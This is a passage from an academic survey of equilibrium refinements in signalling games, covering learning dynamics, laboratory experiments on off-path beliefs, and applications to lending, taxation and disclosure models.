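These models concern steady states and leave open whether a society would reach one. In *Learning to Signal in Markets*, Nöldeke and Samuelson (1994) model a market with many workers and employers, in which education and wages come in finite steps. From time to time, people observe the market and switch to a best reply if they aren't already playing one. Occasionally an entrant replaces someone. The entrant knows the wages for the amounts of education that workers currently choose but has to guess the wages for other amounts. Nöldeke and Samuelson study what happens as entrants become very rare.

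Employers' beliefs about an unused amount of education now depend on who happens to try it. Suppose one worker in ten is a low type and everyone pools on zero education. One high-type entrant who guesses that 0.15 units will bring a wage of 2 can set off the sequence behind Stiglitz's objection, in which other high types follow, then low types do, and everyone may end up with 0.15 units.

Experiments can also take the market from pooling to the Riley outcome and back again, so it never settles on one outcome. Grossman and Perry's test rejects every equilibrium of this game. When no equilibrium passes such a test, Nöldeke and Samuelson suggest using a set of recurring outcomes instead. If low types are a clear majority, the Riley outcome is the best equilibrium for high types. The market then settles there from any starting point, provided each type strictly prefers its own level of education.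 Any outcome the market settles on in this way must be undefeated.

Fudenberg and He's result leads to a different conclusion when low types are rare. In a finite version of the game with small enough steps, pooling on zero is ruled out because it fails the intuitive criterion. In their steady states, experienced low types can count on the pooling wage, whereas in Nöldeke and Samuelson's market one successful experiment can lower that wage.

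Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, finds that markets often reach outcomes that convey only some information. Wagner lets players either imitate those who do well or switch gradually to best replies. In the simplest version, workers choose either no education or a single positive amount, and employers either ignore education or take it at face value. If the positive amount is less than one unit, in one equilibrium all high types acquire it and low types sometimes do. With two equally common types and 0.5 units, half the low types acquire it, and employers take education at face value half the time. Gradual best replies can lead to this mixture, while imitation makes play cycle around it. When Wagner adds a larger amount that allows full separation, more starting points lead to the mixed outcome than to separation.

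The intuitive criterion rules out such mixtures in the full education game, but Wagner's employers can choose from only a few wages. In the example, two thirds of educated workers are high types, so an employer free to set any wage would pay educated workers 1.67. Wagner's employers also cannot pay the average wage to workers without education and 2 to a rare graduate, the combination that breaks pooling under the intuitive criterion. The results show that partial separation can attract learners, but not that it would if employers could set any wage.

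### How much experience does it take?

The amount of patience needed varies greatly between games. In a version of the entry game with three infinitely lived players, Fudenberg and He assume that senders initially lean slightly towards expecting refusal and that the receiver suspects low types. Senders who care only about the present stay out forever. If $\delta$ is at least 0.92, the high type eventually enters and the receiver accepts.

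In the quiche equilibrium, a surly sender who tries beer gains 1 if the receiver spares him and loses 1 if she duels. If he thinks it equally likely that receivers always spare beer-drinkers or always duel them, trying beer once is worthwhile for any $\beta$ above zero.

In the education game with one low type in a hundred, employers pay 1.99 when both types choose zero education. If a high type instead chose an amount of education that only a high type could want, his payoff would rise by less than 0.005 if employers paid 2, and fall by almost 1 if they paid 1. With the same even odds, he experiments only if $\beta$ is above about 0.995. Even if he values all his future payoffs equally, he must expect to play about 200 rounds. Results for the limit of perfect patience don't show this difference between the two games.

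The results also depend on who gets to learn. Clark and Fudenberg could not derive interesting restrictions when senders and receivers play equally often. In a laboratory experiment, Fudenberg and Vespa found that more senders stayed out when they kept one type throughout than when their type changed from round to round (*Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, 2019). A firm that hires every year can find out how workers respond to different offers. Most workers choose their education only once, so they would have to learn from other people's experience. Fudenberg and He's basic model does not include that kind of learning.

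## What do people do and believe in laboratory games?

Economists have tested several refinements by paying people to play signalling games in a laboratory. Subjects often reach the equilibrium that a refinement selects, but their choices seem to depend more on the payoffs in each equilibrium and on which types tried which message first than on the refinement's reasoning. Few experiments have asked subjects what they believe after an unexpected message, even though the refinements are meant to answer that question.

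### Six pairs of equilibria

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) designed six games for *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*. Each game has two pooling equilibria, one of which passes a stricter test than the other. The sender has two equally likely types and three messages, and the receiver has three actions. Each of the 13 sessions had six subjects, mostly students, and a computer paired them again at random every period. A group usually played one game for ten periods, then moved on to another. Subjects earned about $20 on average.

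The table gives the payoffs of the two sender types in each equilibrium and the percentage of pairs whose message and action matched that equilibrium in periods six to ten.

| Stricter and weaker test | Sender's payoffs, stricter | Sender's payoffs, weaker | Chose stricter | Chose weaker | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, Nash | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 73 | 22 | 5 |
| Intuitive, sequential | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 68 | 3 | 29 |
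| Divine, intuitive | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 43 | 10 | 47 |
| Universally divine, divine | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 37 | 32 | 31 |
| NWBR, universally divine | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 20 | 43 | 37 |
| Stable, NWBR | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 56 | 6 | 38 |

The game that tests the intuitive criterion has the same equilibrium payoffs as the breakfast game. Each type prefers a different equilibrium, and only the second type could gain by leaving the weaker equilibrium. Just 3% of pairs ended up in that weaker equilibrium. One group played the game for 20 periods, and all its outcomes in the last ten were intuitive.

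Because the tests are nested, the stricter equilibrium in each of the six games is also the stable one, so every game tests stability. Subjects reached the stable outcome between 20% and 73% of the time, depending on the game. Banks and colleagues therefore reject the reading that people follow the stricter test as far as divinity and then stop, with an odd exception for stability. Results for the intuitive criterion are just as uneven. Both equilibria in the divinity game pass it, but together they account for only 53% of outcomes.

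The choices also fit a simpler pattern based on payoffs. Subjects clearly favoured the stricter equilibrium in the four games where it gives the average sender at least as much as the weaker one. In the two games where it gives him less, they split about evenly or favoured the weaker one. With only six games this could be a coincidence, and Banks and colleagues found no simple rule that explained the messages outside both equilibria. Still, the result for stability is less impressive because both types get 3 in the stable equilibrium and 2 in the other.

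Senders caused most of the departures from equilibrium. Both types are supposed to send the same message in these games, but senders tended to choose the equilibrium message that was better for their own type. In the game that tests the intuitive criterion, 90% of senders of the second type sent the intuitive message in the later periods, but only half of those of the first type did. Receivers who saw this message chose the equilibrium response 63 times out of 65.

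### Which types try a message first

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested equilibrium dominance in 1992 with a laboratory version of the breakfast game. Banks and colleagues note that the two types in this experiment tended to choose different messages. In their review of this line of work, Schmidt and Buell report that the results support the intuitive criterion, but that some groups settled on equilibria the criterion cannot explain.

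Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, used some games with two Nash equilibria, only one of them sequential, and others with two sequential equilibria, only one of which satisfies equilibrium dominance. They varied the payoffs without changing which equilibria existed or which was more refined. Subjects adjusted differently under different payoffs, and in some versions they reached the less refined equilibrium more often. A refinement cannot explain this because it selects the same equilibrium in every version.

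Brandts and Holt's explanation, as described in Possajennikov's *Belief Formation in a Signaling Game without Common Prior* (2017), depends on where play starts. Each player first treats all of the other player's choices as equally likely and picks a best response. Players then observe what others do and respond to that. The sender types' first choices therefore determine what receivers learn to associate with each message.

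This account fits the intuitive-criterion game of Banks and colleagues well. A first type who thinks the three responses are equally likely expects 2.33 from the message that belongs to neither equilibrium, and 2 or less from the others. A second type expects the most from the intuitive message. Receivers who learn this pattern will answer the non-equilibrium message with their best reply to a first type, which gives the first type only 1. He could get 2 by sending the intuitive message. In periods six to ten, half the first types sent the intuitive message, and 32% still sent the non-equilibrium one.

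The same process can lead away from the intuitive equilibrium. Suppose that in the breakfast game each type's payoff from a duel after its favourite breakfast is 3 lower than before. The game still has the same two equilibria, and the intuitive criterion still rejects the one in which everyone eats quiche. But a wimp who thinks a duel is as likely as not now expects 0.5 from quiche and 1 from beer, while a surly sender with the same belief expects 0.5 from beer and 1 from quiche. So wimps start with beer and surly types with quiche. If receivers notice this before senders revise their expectations, receivers will duel beer-drinkers. Wimps then switch to quiche, and everyone eats quiche. Receivers have learned from experience to believe that beer-drinkers are wimps, although this belief looks perverse if one considers only which type could gain by switching to beer.

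Anderson and Camerer (2000), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, fitted learning models to Brandts and Holt's data. They found that the process predicts the direction in which subjects switch, but not how fast. The experience-weighted attraction model, in which players come to favour choices that earned or would have earned high payoffs, predicted the speed better. Some models that treat a sender's unchosen messages differently did slightly better still.

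David Cooper, John Kagel and colleagues found gradual adjustment in limit-pricing games too. In these games, an incumbent firm that knows its own costs chooses its output, and a rival then decides whether to enter the market. Subjects playing the incumbent usually began with the output that would be best without a rival, and only later learned to use output as a signal. Cooper and Kagel also found that teams of two learned to play strategically faster than individuals did.

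### When both types prefer to pool

In the education game with few low types, the intuitive criterion selects an outcome that is worse for everyone. Two experiments suggest that people resist such outcomes.

In *Equilibrium Dominance in Experimental Financial Markets* (Cadsby, Frank and Maksimovic, 1998), subjects played firms that needed money for an investment and knew more about their own value than the investors did. A firm could burn some money as a signal. Equilibrium dominance often predicted play badly when the game had another sequential equilibrium that was better for the players. Play seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could gain by leaving an equilibrium if investors recognised it. The size of this gain doesn't matter for the intuitive criterion as long as it is positive.

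In Schmidt and Buell's comparison of the intuitive criterion with undefeated equilibrium, 228 participants each played 12 rounds, six as a firm and six as an investor, with a new anonymous partner every round. The firm learns whether its market is big or small and decides how many stores to open. The investor sees the number of stores and assigns the firm a value.

In one scenario, 65% of firms have a big market. If both types open five stores and the investor gives them an average valuation, a big-market firm earns 84 cents and a small-market firm earns 63. If they separate, the big-market firm opens seven stores and earns 67 cents, while the small-market firm opens four and earns 52. The intuitive criterion rejects pooling because a small-market firm that opened six stores could earn at most 59 cents, less than it gets from pooling, while a big-market firm could earn 89, which is more.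 Undefeated equilibrium selects pooling because it pays both types more than separation.

Across all six scenarios, 63.5% of firms' choices fitted undefeated equilibrium and 20.9% fitted the intuitive criterion. Random choice would have fitted each one a third of the time. Participants who said they understood the game well were more likely to pool than those who did not, so confusion does not obviously explain the pooling.

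These results count against the intuitive criterion as a prediction, but they come from the setting where it is hardest to defend, because participants met each scenario only once as a firm and no convention had time to form. Undefeated equilibrium does not explain everything either. Schmidt and Buell changed a price in the underlying model so that pooling paid a big-market firm 11% more than separation, down from 25%. Undefeated equilibrium still selected pooling, but the share of big-market firms that chose it fell by 19 percentage points.

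### Why deviations are hard to interpret

Choices in the laboratory are poor evidence of what receivers believe after a message they were sure nobody would send. Once subjects settle on an equilibrium, nobody sends the off-path message, so the data don't show how receivers would respond to it. When the message does appear, play usually hasn't settled, so the receiver had no firm expectation for it to contradict. In five of the six games of Banks and colleagues, more than a quarter of later outcomes matched neither equilibrium, so subjects had little reason to be surprised by any message.

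Fudenberg and Vespa got around part of this problem by comparing two treatments of the same signalling game. Learning theory predicts a Nash equilibrium in one treatment but allows senders in the other to keep a mistaken fear they never test. The difference in play is therefore evidence about beliefs that no single treatment could reveal.

When subjects deviate, their motives are often unclear. In *Off-Path Beliefs*, Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) point out that deviations are frequent in the best-known experiments on games with several moves, and that altruism, fairness, social norms, attitudes to risk or concern for reputation could explain them. For example, someone who turns down an insultingly small share of a sum of money may be angry rather than mistaken. A receiver who suspects such motives is reasoning about a different game from the one the analyst wrote down.

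Subjects can also behave as forward induction predicts without reasoning that way. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, describe an experiment in which one player could take a guaranteed payoff or give it up to play a coordination game. When the guaranteed payoff was large enough, giving it up made sense only for a player who was aiming for more in the game, and the results fitted that inference. But play was affected in the same way when the guaranteed payoff was too small to support the inference.

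Brandts and colleagues found mixed results in their own experiment, in which 108 participants played for 25 periods. In one of its two games, an incumbent and then a rival could each pay in advance half the cost of entering a market. A rival who pays and then stays out has wasted her money, so by forward induction the incumbent should infer from her payment that she will enter, and leave her the market. Advance payments did affect who entered, but incumbents ended up with the market to themselves three times as often as rivals, apparently because many players thought the first mover should have it.

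### Asking players what they believe

Possajennikov asked subjects for their beliefs directly. Each cell below gives the sender's payoff in points, then the receiver's.

| Type and message | Response $a_1$ | Response $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First type, $m_1$ | 15, 10 | 80, 80 |
| First type, $m_2$ | 25, 10 | 50, 50 |
| Second type, $m_1$ | 80, 80 | 15, 30 |
| Second type, $m_2$ | 50, 50 | 25, 30 |

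The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, first types send $m_1$ and second types send $m_2$; in the other, they do the reverse. Both messages are sent in both equilibria, so the experiment is evidence about how beliefs form, but not directly about off-path beliefs.

The 216 subjects kept their roles for 36 periods. Nearly all of them played in groups of four senders and four receivers, with new random pairs each period. The probability that a sender was a first type was 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and about half the subjects knew which. In the first period and every fifth period after that, receivers stated how likely they thought the sender was to be a first type, and senders stated how likely they thought each response was. More accurate statements earned more points.

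When the probability of a first type is 1/4, Brandts and Holt's process predicts that the equilibrium depends on whether receivers know this probability. Both types start with $m_1$, which pays more on average if the two responses are equally likely. Receivers who know that second types are more common choose $a_1$. This gives first types only 15, so they switch to $m_2$. Receivers who do not know the probability, and assume it is 1/2, choose $a_2$. Second types then do badly and switch to $m_2$, and play moves towards the other equilibrium.

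Subjects' first beliefs were close to what the process assumes. Of the 56 receivers who did not know the probability, 31 put it at exactly 50%. The average belief was 56% after $m_1$ and 48% after $m_2$, which is not a significant difference. In effect, these receivers began with passive conjectures. This need not be an error, because Bayes' rule also leaves beliefs unchanged for someone who has no idea which type sends which message. Senders who did not know the probability greatly overestimated how often receivers would choose $a_1$. They expected it a little under half the time, and receivers chose it less than a fifth of the time.

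Beliefs then moved slowly towards experience. In the best-fitting model, a subject starts as if she had seen a certain number of cases of each type before the experiment. That number was 5.3 for beliefs about how common the types were, but only 2.3 for beliefs about which type had sent a given message. If she then saw the second type five times in a row, her estimate of the first type's probability would fall from 50% to about 34% for senders overall, and to about 24% for senders of that message. Receivers apparently revised their beliefs about senders' behaviour faster than their beliefs about how common each type was.

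These starting points had lasting effects. When the true probability was 1/4 and subjects knew it, first types sent $m_1$ only 20% of the time in the last 16 periods, close to the predicted equilibrium. When subjects did not know it, first types sent $m_1$ 63% of the time, and most groups settled on neither equilibrium. The payoffs and the true probability were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that initial beliefs affect which equilibrium people reach, if they reach one at all.

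Stated beliefs deserve some caution, because subjects earned no more from their statements than they would have by always answering 50%. Subjects evidently took their stated beliefs seriously, though, since receivers' actions were best responses to them about 80% of the time. *Experimental study of cursed equilibrium in a signaling game* (Szembrot, 2025) also found that stated beliefs showed a lot of uncertainty about other players' strategies. In that experiment, voters judged candidates who could announce their policy or take no position, and a Bayesian voter would suspect a silent candidate of being an extremist.

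### After a move that hardly anyone makes

Gonçalves and colleagues wanted off-path moves that were both rare and impossible to mistake for generosity or strategy, so they removed the opponent. In their first experiment, 225 people in the United Kingdom chose between sums of money online. They made nine choices between a larger and a smaller amount. Then, 27 times, they chose one of two boxes and took one of the two amounts inside it.

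Suppose one box contains £1.35 and £1.45, and the other contains £0.95 and £1.05. Anyone who wants as much money as possible picks the first box and takes £1.45. Picking the second box is an off-path move because it gives up the highest amount.

Another 225 people predicted these choices, and accurate predictions raised their chance of a £3 bonus. They stated how likely someone was to pick each box, and then how likely a person who had picked it was to take the smaller amount. They had to answer the second question even about a box they thought nobody would pick, so the experiment directly measured beliefs after an event that the believer considered impossible.

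| Mistake | How often people made it | How often others expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the smaller of two amounts, with no boxes | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Picking the worse box | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| Taking the smaller amount after picking the better box | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Taking the smaller amount after picking the worse box | 12.7% | 18.5% |

People who had picked the worse box were about seven times as likely to make another mistake as those who had picked the better one, because some people are more careless than others. Those who made more mistakes in the nine simple choices also picked the worse box more often, with a correlation of 0.64. The chance of a second mistake rose by about 23 percentage points for every extra pound a person gave up by picking the worse box.

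Observers only partly understood this. They overestimated how often people made mistakes overall, but raised their estimate too little after the worse box. Gonçalves and colleagues compared the change in beliefs with the change that the choices would have justified, and found that observers used about a ninth of the information.

The most confident observers revised their expectations least. About 13% of observers always gave the worse box a zero probability of being picked. When asked to suppose that someone had picked it anyway, they expected no more mistakes than before. Observers who had given it a probability between 5% and 10% revised their expectations much more.

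The confident observers followed the textbook advice to treat a deviation as a fluke that is unlikely to happen again, but for the people they were predicting, one mistake was a good predictor of the next. This conflicts with Kreps and Wilson's consistency, which treats a player's mistakes at different points as independent. Merotto and Wolitzky objected to independence because of shocks that affect several players, and these data give a similar reason to doubt it for a single player.

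Even in this design, some off-path moves were not clearly accidents. People picked the worse box more often when its smaller amount was higher than the smaller amount in the better box, and observers expected this. Some people may have been protecting themselves against a later slip. If so, they were too cautious, because this would make sense only if they expected to slip more than one time in six, and people took the smaller amount at most 4.4% of the time in each of the simple choices.

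The experiment also bears on the quiche equilibrium, which requires wimps to drink beer by mistake at least nine times as often as surly types. People picked the worse box less often when it cost them more, and observers expected the cost to matter even more than it did. If drinking beer leads to a duel, it lowers a wimp's payoff by 3 and a surly sender's by 1. Wimps should therefore drink beer by mistake less often than surly types, and receivers who think like these observers should expect that. The evidence is indirect, since nobody in the experiment had an opponent or a type to hide. But it counts against the mistakes that the quiche equilibrium requires, and it does not depend on assuming that the sender deviated on purpose.

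## How much does the choice of criterion change a model's conclusions?

Economists usually turn to these criteria when their model has too many equilibria to yield a prediction. In some recent models the main result depends on which criterion is used, while in others it would hold without any.

### Loans that some borrowers will not repay

*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* opens with an example in which a borrower knows how much he owns and a lender does not. The borrower offers an interest rate $r$, and the lender decides how much to lend, $i$. Lending costs her $i+\tfrac12 i^2$, and the loan is worth $2i$ to him. If he repays $i+ri$, he gets $i-ri$. If he defaults, a court gives the lender everything he owns, $\theta$, and he gets $2i-\theta$. One borrower in five is poor and owns 0.1. The others are rich and can own any amount above 0.3, so suppose they own 1.

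In one equilibrium, every borrower offers a rate of 0.5, the lender lends 0.2, and each borrower owes 0.3. Rich borrowers repay and get 0.1, while poor ones default and get 0.3. If a borrower offered a different rate, the lender would assume he was poor.

Suppose a borrower offers a rate of 0.19. A lender who was sure of repayment would lend 0.19, and no belief would make her lend more. A poor borrower would default on that loan and get $2\times0.19-0.1=0.28$, which is less than his equilibrium payoff of 0.3. The lower rate doesn't benefit him because he never pays the interest. A rich borrower would get $0.19\times0.81\approx0.154$, which is more than his equilibrium payoff of 0.1. Under the intuitive criterion the lender must therefore conclude that the borrower is rich, and the equilibrium fails.

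A similar deviation breaks every equilibrium in which some borrowers repay a loan and others default on the same terms. The only equilibrium left is full pooling, in which every borrower offers a rate of about 0.092 and the lender lends 0.092. The debt is then exactly 0.1, which even a poor borrower will repay, and both types get 0.083. The lender's belief does not affect her response to this rate, so any borrower can be sure of getting 0.083 by offering it.

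The general theorem is that every type earns what the least trustworthy type would earn if the other side recognised him, whatever the proportions of the types. If 99% of borrowers were rich, an equilibrium with some default could give each of them 0.24, almost as much as the 0.25 they would get if the lender knew they were rich. Under the criterion, they still get only 0.083. The paper draws the policy lesson that a credit rating helps only if some grade excludes the worst borrowers, and that everyone in a grade borrows on the terms that suit its weakest member.

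### Would another criterion agree?

The paper proves that the result also holds under D1, divinity and the never-a-weak-best-response test. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the proof applies each test together with the intuitive criterion, which already leaves a single payoff. A stricter test can then only keep that payoff or reject everything. The proof shows that these tests keep it. A poor borrower gains as much as a rich one from any loan he repays and more from one he defaults on, so he is always the most eager to deviate, and none of the tests excludes him.

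The paper does not consider Grossman and Perry's test or undefeated equilibrium, but the first is easy to apply to its example. Suppose everyone offers 0.092 except one borrower, who offers 0.5 and so in effect announces that he could be either type. A lender who believes him keeps her prior and lends 0.2. A poor borrower then gets 0.3 and a rich one 0.1, so both types gain and the announcement is credible. Full pooling therefore fails the test. The other equilibria also fail, because in each of them a rich borrower can credibly identify himself, so no equilibrium passes with these numbers.

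Undefeated equilibrium gives yet another answer, an equilibrium at 0.625. Both types prefer the equilibrium at 0.5 to full pooling, so it defeats full pooling, and the equilibrium at 0.625 defeats the one at 0.5 for the same reason. Nothing defeats the equilibrium at 0.625, because no equilibrium gives rich borrowers more, and poor borrowers do badly whenever the lender recognises them.

| Everyone offers | Amount lent | Poor borrower gets | Rich borrower gets | Lender gets |
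|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625, and the poor default | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.113 | 0.065 |
| 0.5, and the poor default | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 0.19, and all repay | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.012 |
| 0.092, and all repay | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.004 |

The third row shows where Stiglitz's objection leads, though it is not an equilibrium. If all rich borrowers moved from 0.5 to 0.19, the lender would know that anyone still offering 0.5 was poor. She would lend him only 0.067, and he would get 0.033. Poor borrowers would therefore offer 0.19 as well, and rich borrowers would end up with 0.068 instead of 0.1. Any borrower could then secure 0.083 by offering 0.092. The deviation can thus lead to the outcome the intuitive criterion selects, although everyone, including the lender, was better off at the start.

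So the claim that hidden commitment power is worthless depends on how the lender interprets an unexpected offer. Earlier work reached the opposite conclusion, but it studied repeated relationships and selected equilibria that were efficient or best for the party offering the contract. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* acknowledges that either difference could explain the conflicting results. The policy lesson also depends on the lender's interpretation. If the equilibrium at 0.5 persisted and the share of rich borrowers rose from 80% to 90%, a rich borrower's payoff would rise from 0.1 to 0.175, even with the worst borrowers still in the pool.

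### When a weaker assumption would do

*Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) uses D1 in a model of taxation. A ruling elite knows whether public spending is valuable, but citizens do not. The elite either spends tax revenue on public goods or keeps it as rents, apart from a share that institutions force it to pass on. Citizens decide how much income to declare, partly by considering what would happen if everyone did the same. They declare more if they see public spending and believe it is valuable.

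Suppose public spending is worth 0.7 per unit in good times and 0.2 in bad times, and citizens put a weight of 0.4 on the moral question. The elite must give citizens 0.3 for each unit it keeps, and the enforcement parameter is 1. The elite then gets 0.212 from taking rents, whether times are good or bad. In good times, it gets 0.243 from providing public goods if citizens infer that times are good, but only 0.190 if they infer that times are bad. In bad times, it gets at most 0.069 from providing public goods.

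In one equilibrium, the elite provides public goods only in good times. Both choices occur in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule determines citizens' beliefs and D1 does not restrict them. In another equilibrium, the elite always takes rents because citizens would take public spending as a sign of bad times. D1 eliminates this second equilibrium, so it is needed only for the stronger conclusion that reform must happen in good times, rather than that it can.

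Even for that purpose, D1 is stronger than necessary. Providing public goods would reduce the payoff of an elite in bad times from 0.212 to at most 0.069, so the intuitive criterion is enough to exclude that type. Muñoz-Sobrado notes that the intuitive criterion gives the same selection and calls D1 a conservative choice for that reason. But the intuitive criterion would have been more cautious, because it assumes less about how citizens reason.

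For other parameter values, the elite provides public goods in both good and bad times, so taking rents is off the equilibrium path. D1 does not restrict beliefs in this case, because citizens who see the elite take rents declare the same income whatever they think public goods are worth, and so no belief would make the deviation profitable for one type and not the other. Muñoz-Sobrado assumes that citizens who see rent-taking infer bad times.

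The assumption that citizens take rents as a sign of bad times matters if conditions tend to persist, because pessimistic citizens declare less in later periods. Muñoz-Sobrado describes this assumption as giving the most demanding condition for the equilibrium, but it helps sustain the equilibrium by making deviation less attractive to the elite. If citizens instead took rents as a sign of good times, the elite would gain from higher declarations later, and the stated condition might not be enough to deter it from deviating.

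*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* depends even less on the choice of criterion. When only the seller has information about quality, its requirement of one common sequence of perturbations has no effect, and the main bound is based on what a seller can guarantee whatever the buyer believes.

In one example, an item's quality is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. Each trader values the item at its quality times a private taste drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. However pessimistic the buyer is after an unexpected price, she cannot think the quality is below 1. A seller with a low-quality item can therefore earn at least what he would earn if she knew its quality, which is 1/12 on average. Half the sellers have such items, so the gains from trade are at least 1/24 in every equilibrium, which is a sixth of the maximum, 1/4.

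The bound is low, and one equilibrium in this example achieves two thirds of the maximum. But a reader can accept the bound without taking a view on off-path beliefs, because it holds in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### Defending a belief, or imposing one

Some models of disclosure involve beliefs that the usual tests do not address. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno 2025) studies an auditor who knows the right value $X$ for an asset. The manager knows only that $X$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9, and she wants to report as high a value as possible. The auditor loses the square of the report's distance from $X$ if he accepts it and 1 if he rejects it, so he rejects any report more than 1 away from $X$. Before she reports, he can name an interval, which must contain $X$.

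If he told her $X$ exactly, she would report $X+1$ and he would lose 1. If he told her nothing, she would report 8. He would reject that report whenever $X$ was below 7, and his expected loss would be 0.83. In his best equilibrium, he tells her which of five equal intervals contains $X$. When he tells her that $X$ is between 1 and 2.6, for example, she reports 2 and he accepts. His expected loss in this equilibrium is about 0.25.

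This equilibrium relies on what Matsuno calls a wishful belief. If the auditor names an unexpected interval, the manager assumes that $X$ is at the top of it and reports 1 more than that. The report is then at least 1 too high, so the auditor cannot gain by naming such an interval.

Matsuno defends the equilibrium with a version of the Grossman-Perry and Farrell tests. In this version, only the auditors whose $X$ lies in the named interval have to gain from naming it, because the others cannot truthfully do so. The equilibrium in which the auditor reveals nothing fails this test. If $X$ is above 3 and at most 4, the auditor can say so. She then reports 4, which he is glad to accept. More generally, every equilibrium with avoidable rejections fails, and the auditor's best equilibrium passes.

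However, the test does not single out the auditor's best equilibrium, so Matsuno's focus on it is a separate choice. If the auditor names one of eight intervals of length 1, the manager's reports are always acceptable and no group of auditors could all gain from another announcement. This equilibrium therefore also passes, although the auditor's expected loss is 1/3. The test also does not explain the wishful belief, because the manager attributes the unexpected message to an auditor who would gain nothing by sending it.

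Antić and Pei (2026) could not find a suitable test for their model in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*. Each generation receives one piece of evidence about whether effort is worthwhile, and may inherit more from its predecessor. It wants its successor to be optimistic, and it chooses which pieces to pass on. It cannot invent evidence, and evidence is sometimes lost on the way.

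The model has an equilibrium in which people pass on only the second-best kind of evidence and hide the best, provided the second-best kind is still good news. If someone did pass on the best kind, his successor would conclude that he must be hiding a lot of bad news, and this belief discourages people from passing it on. Antić and Pei find the belief unreasonable but know of no standard refinement for signalling games that excludes it.

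They therefore restrict the equilibria directly, in one of two ways. The first requires that replacing a piece of evidence with a more favourable one, while keeping the total number the same, makes the successor more optimistic. The second requires people to pass on all the evidence that is more favourable than some threshold, and nothing else. If evidence is rarely lost, either restriction implies that people hide everything except the most favourable kind of evidence in strict equilibria, where nobody is indifferent between choices.

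Part of this conclusion follows almost directly from the restrictions, since a threshold rule, for instance, cannot hide the best evidence while revealing the second best. More surprisingly, moderately good evidence disappears too. Each piece of evidence that someone passes on suggests that earlier generations left out another run of bad news. The less often evidence is lost, the longer these hidden runs are, and only very good evidence can make up for them.

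Other restrictions might lead to different conclusions. Antić and Pei point out that their restrictions conflict with the truth-leaning refinement, which roughly assumes that an indifferent sender tells the whole truth. In a 2025 paper, Ying Gao uses that refinement in a one-shot model and finds that senders sometimes reveal bad news. The models differ in other ways, so the refinement may not be the only reason for the different result.

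### What to check in a model

Readers can't tell exactly what an author has assumed from the name of a criterion alone. Muñoz-Sobrado, for example, applies D1 separately in each period of a longer game, although D1 was not designed for such games, and needs a further assumption where D1 has no effect. It helps to look for the exact off-path belief the author uses to keep or reject each equilibrium.

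A reader can check whether a criterion was needed by dropping it and letting the receiver believe the worst about every unexpected message. The bound on gains from trade still holds under these beliefs. The equilibrium with public spending in good times still exists, but it is no longer the only one, and the result about hidden commitment power no longer holds.

If a result depends on the criterion, it should also be tested under one that explains the deviation differently. Agreement between the intuitive criterion and D1 adds little when the intuitive criterion, the weaker of the two, is already enough to give the result. For the loans, allowing both types to make the same announcement was a much harder test.

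Rejecting one equilibrium also gives only weak support to the author's preferred equilibrium unless the preferred one passes the same test. In the loan example, no equilibrium passes Grossman and Perry's test.
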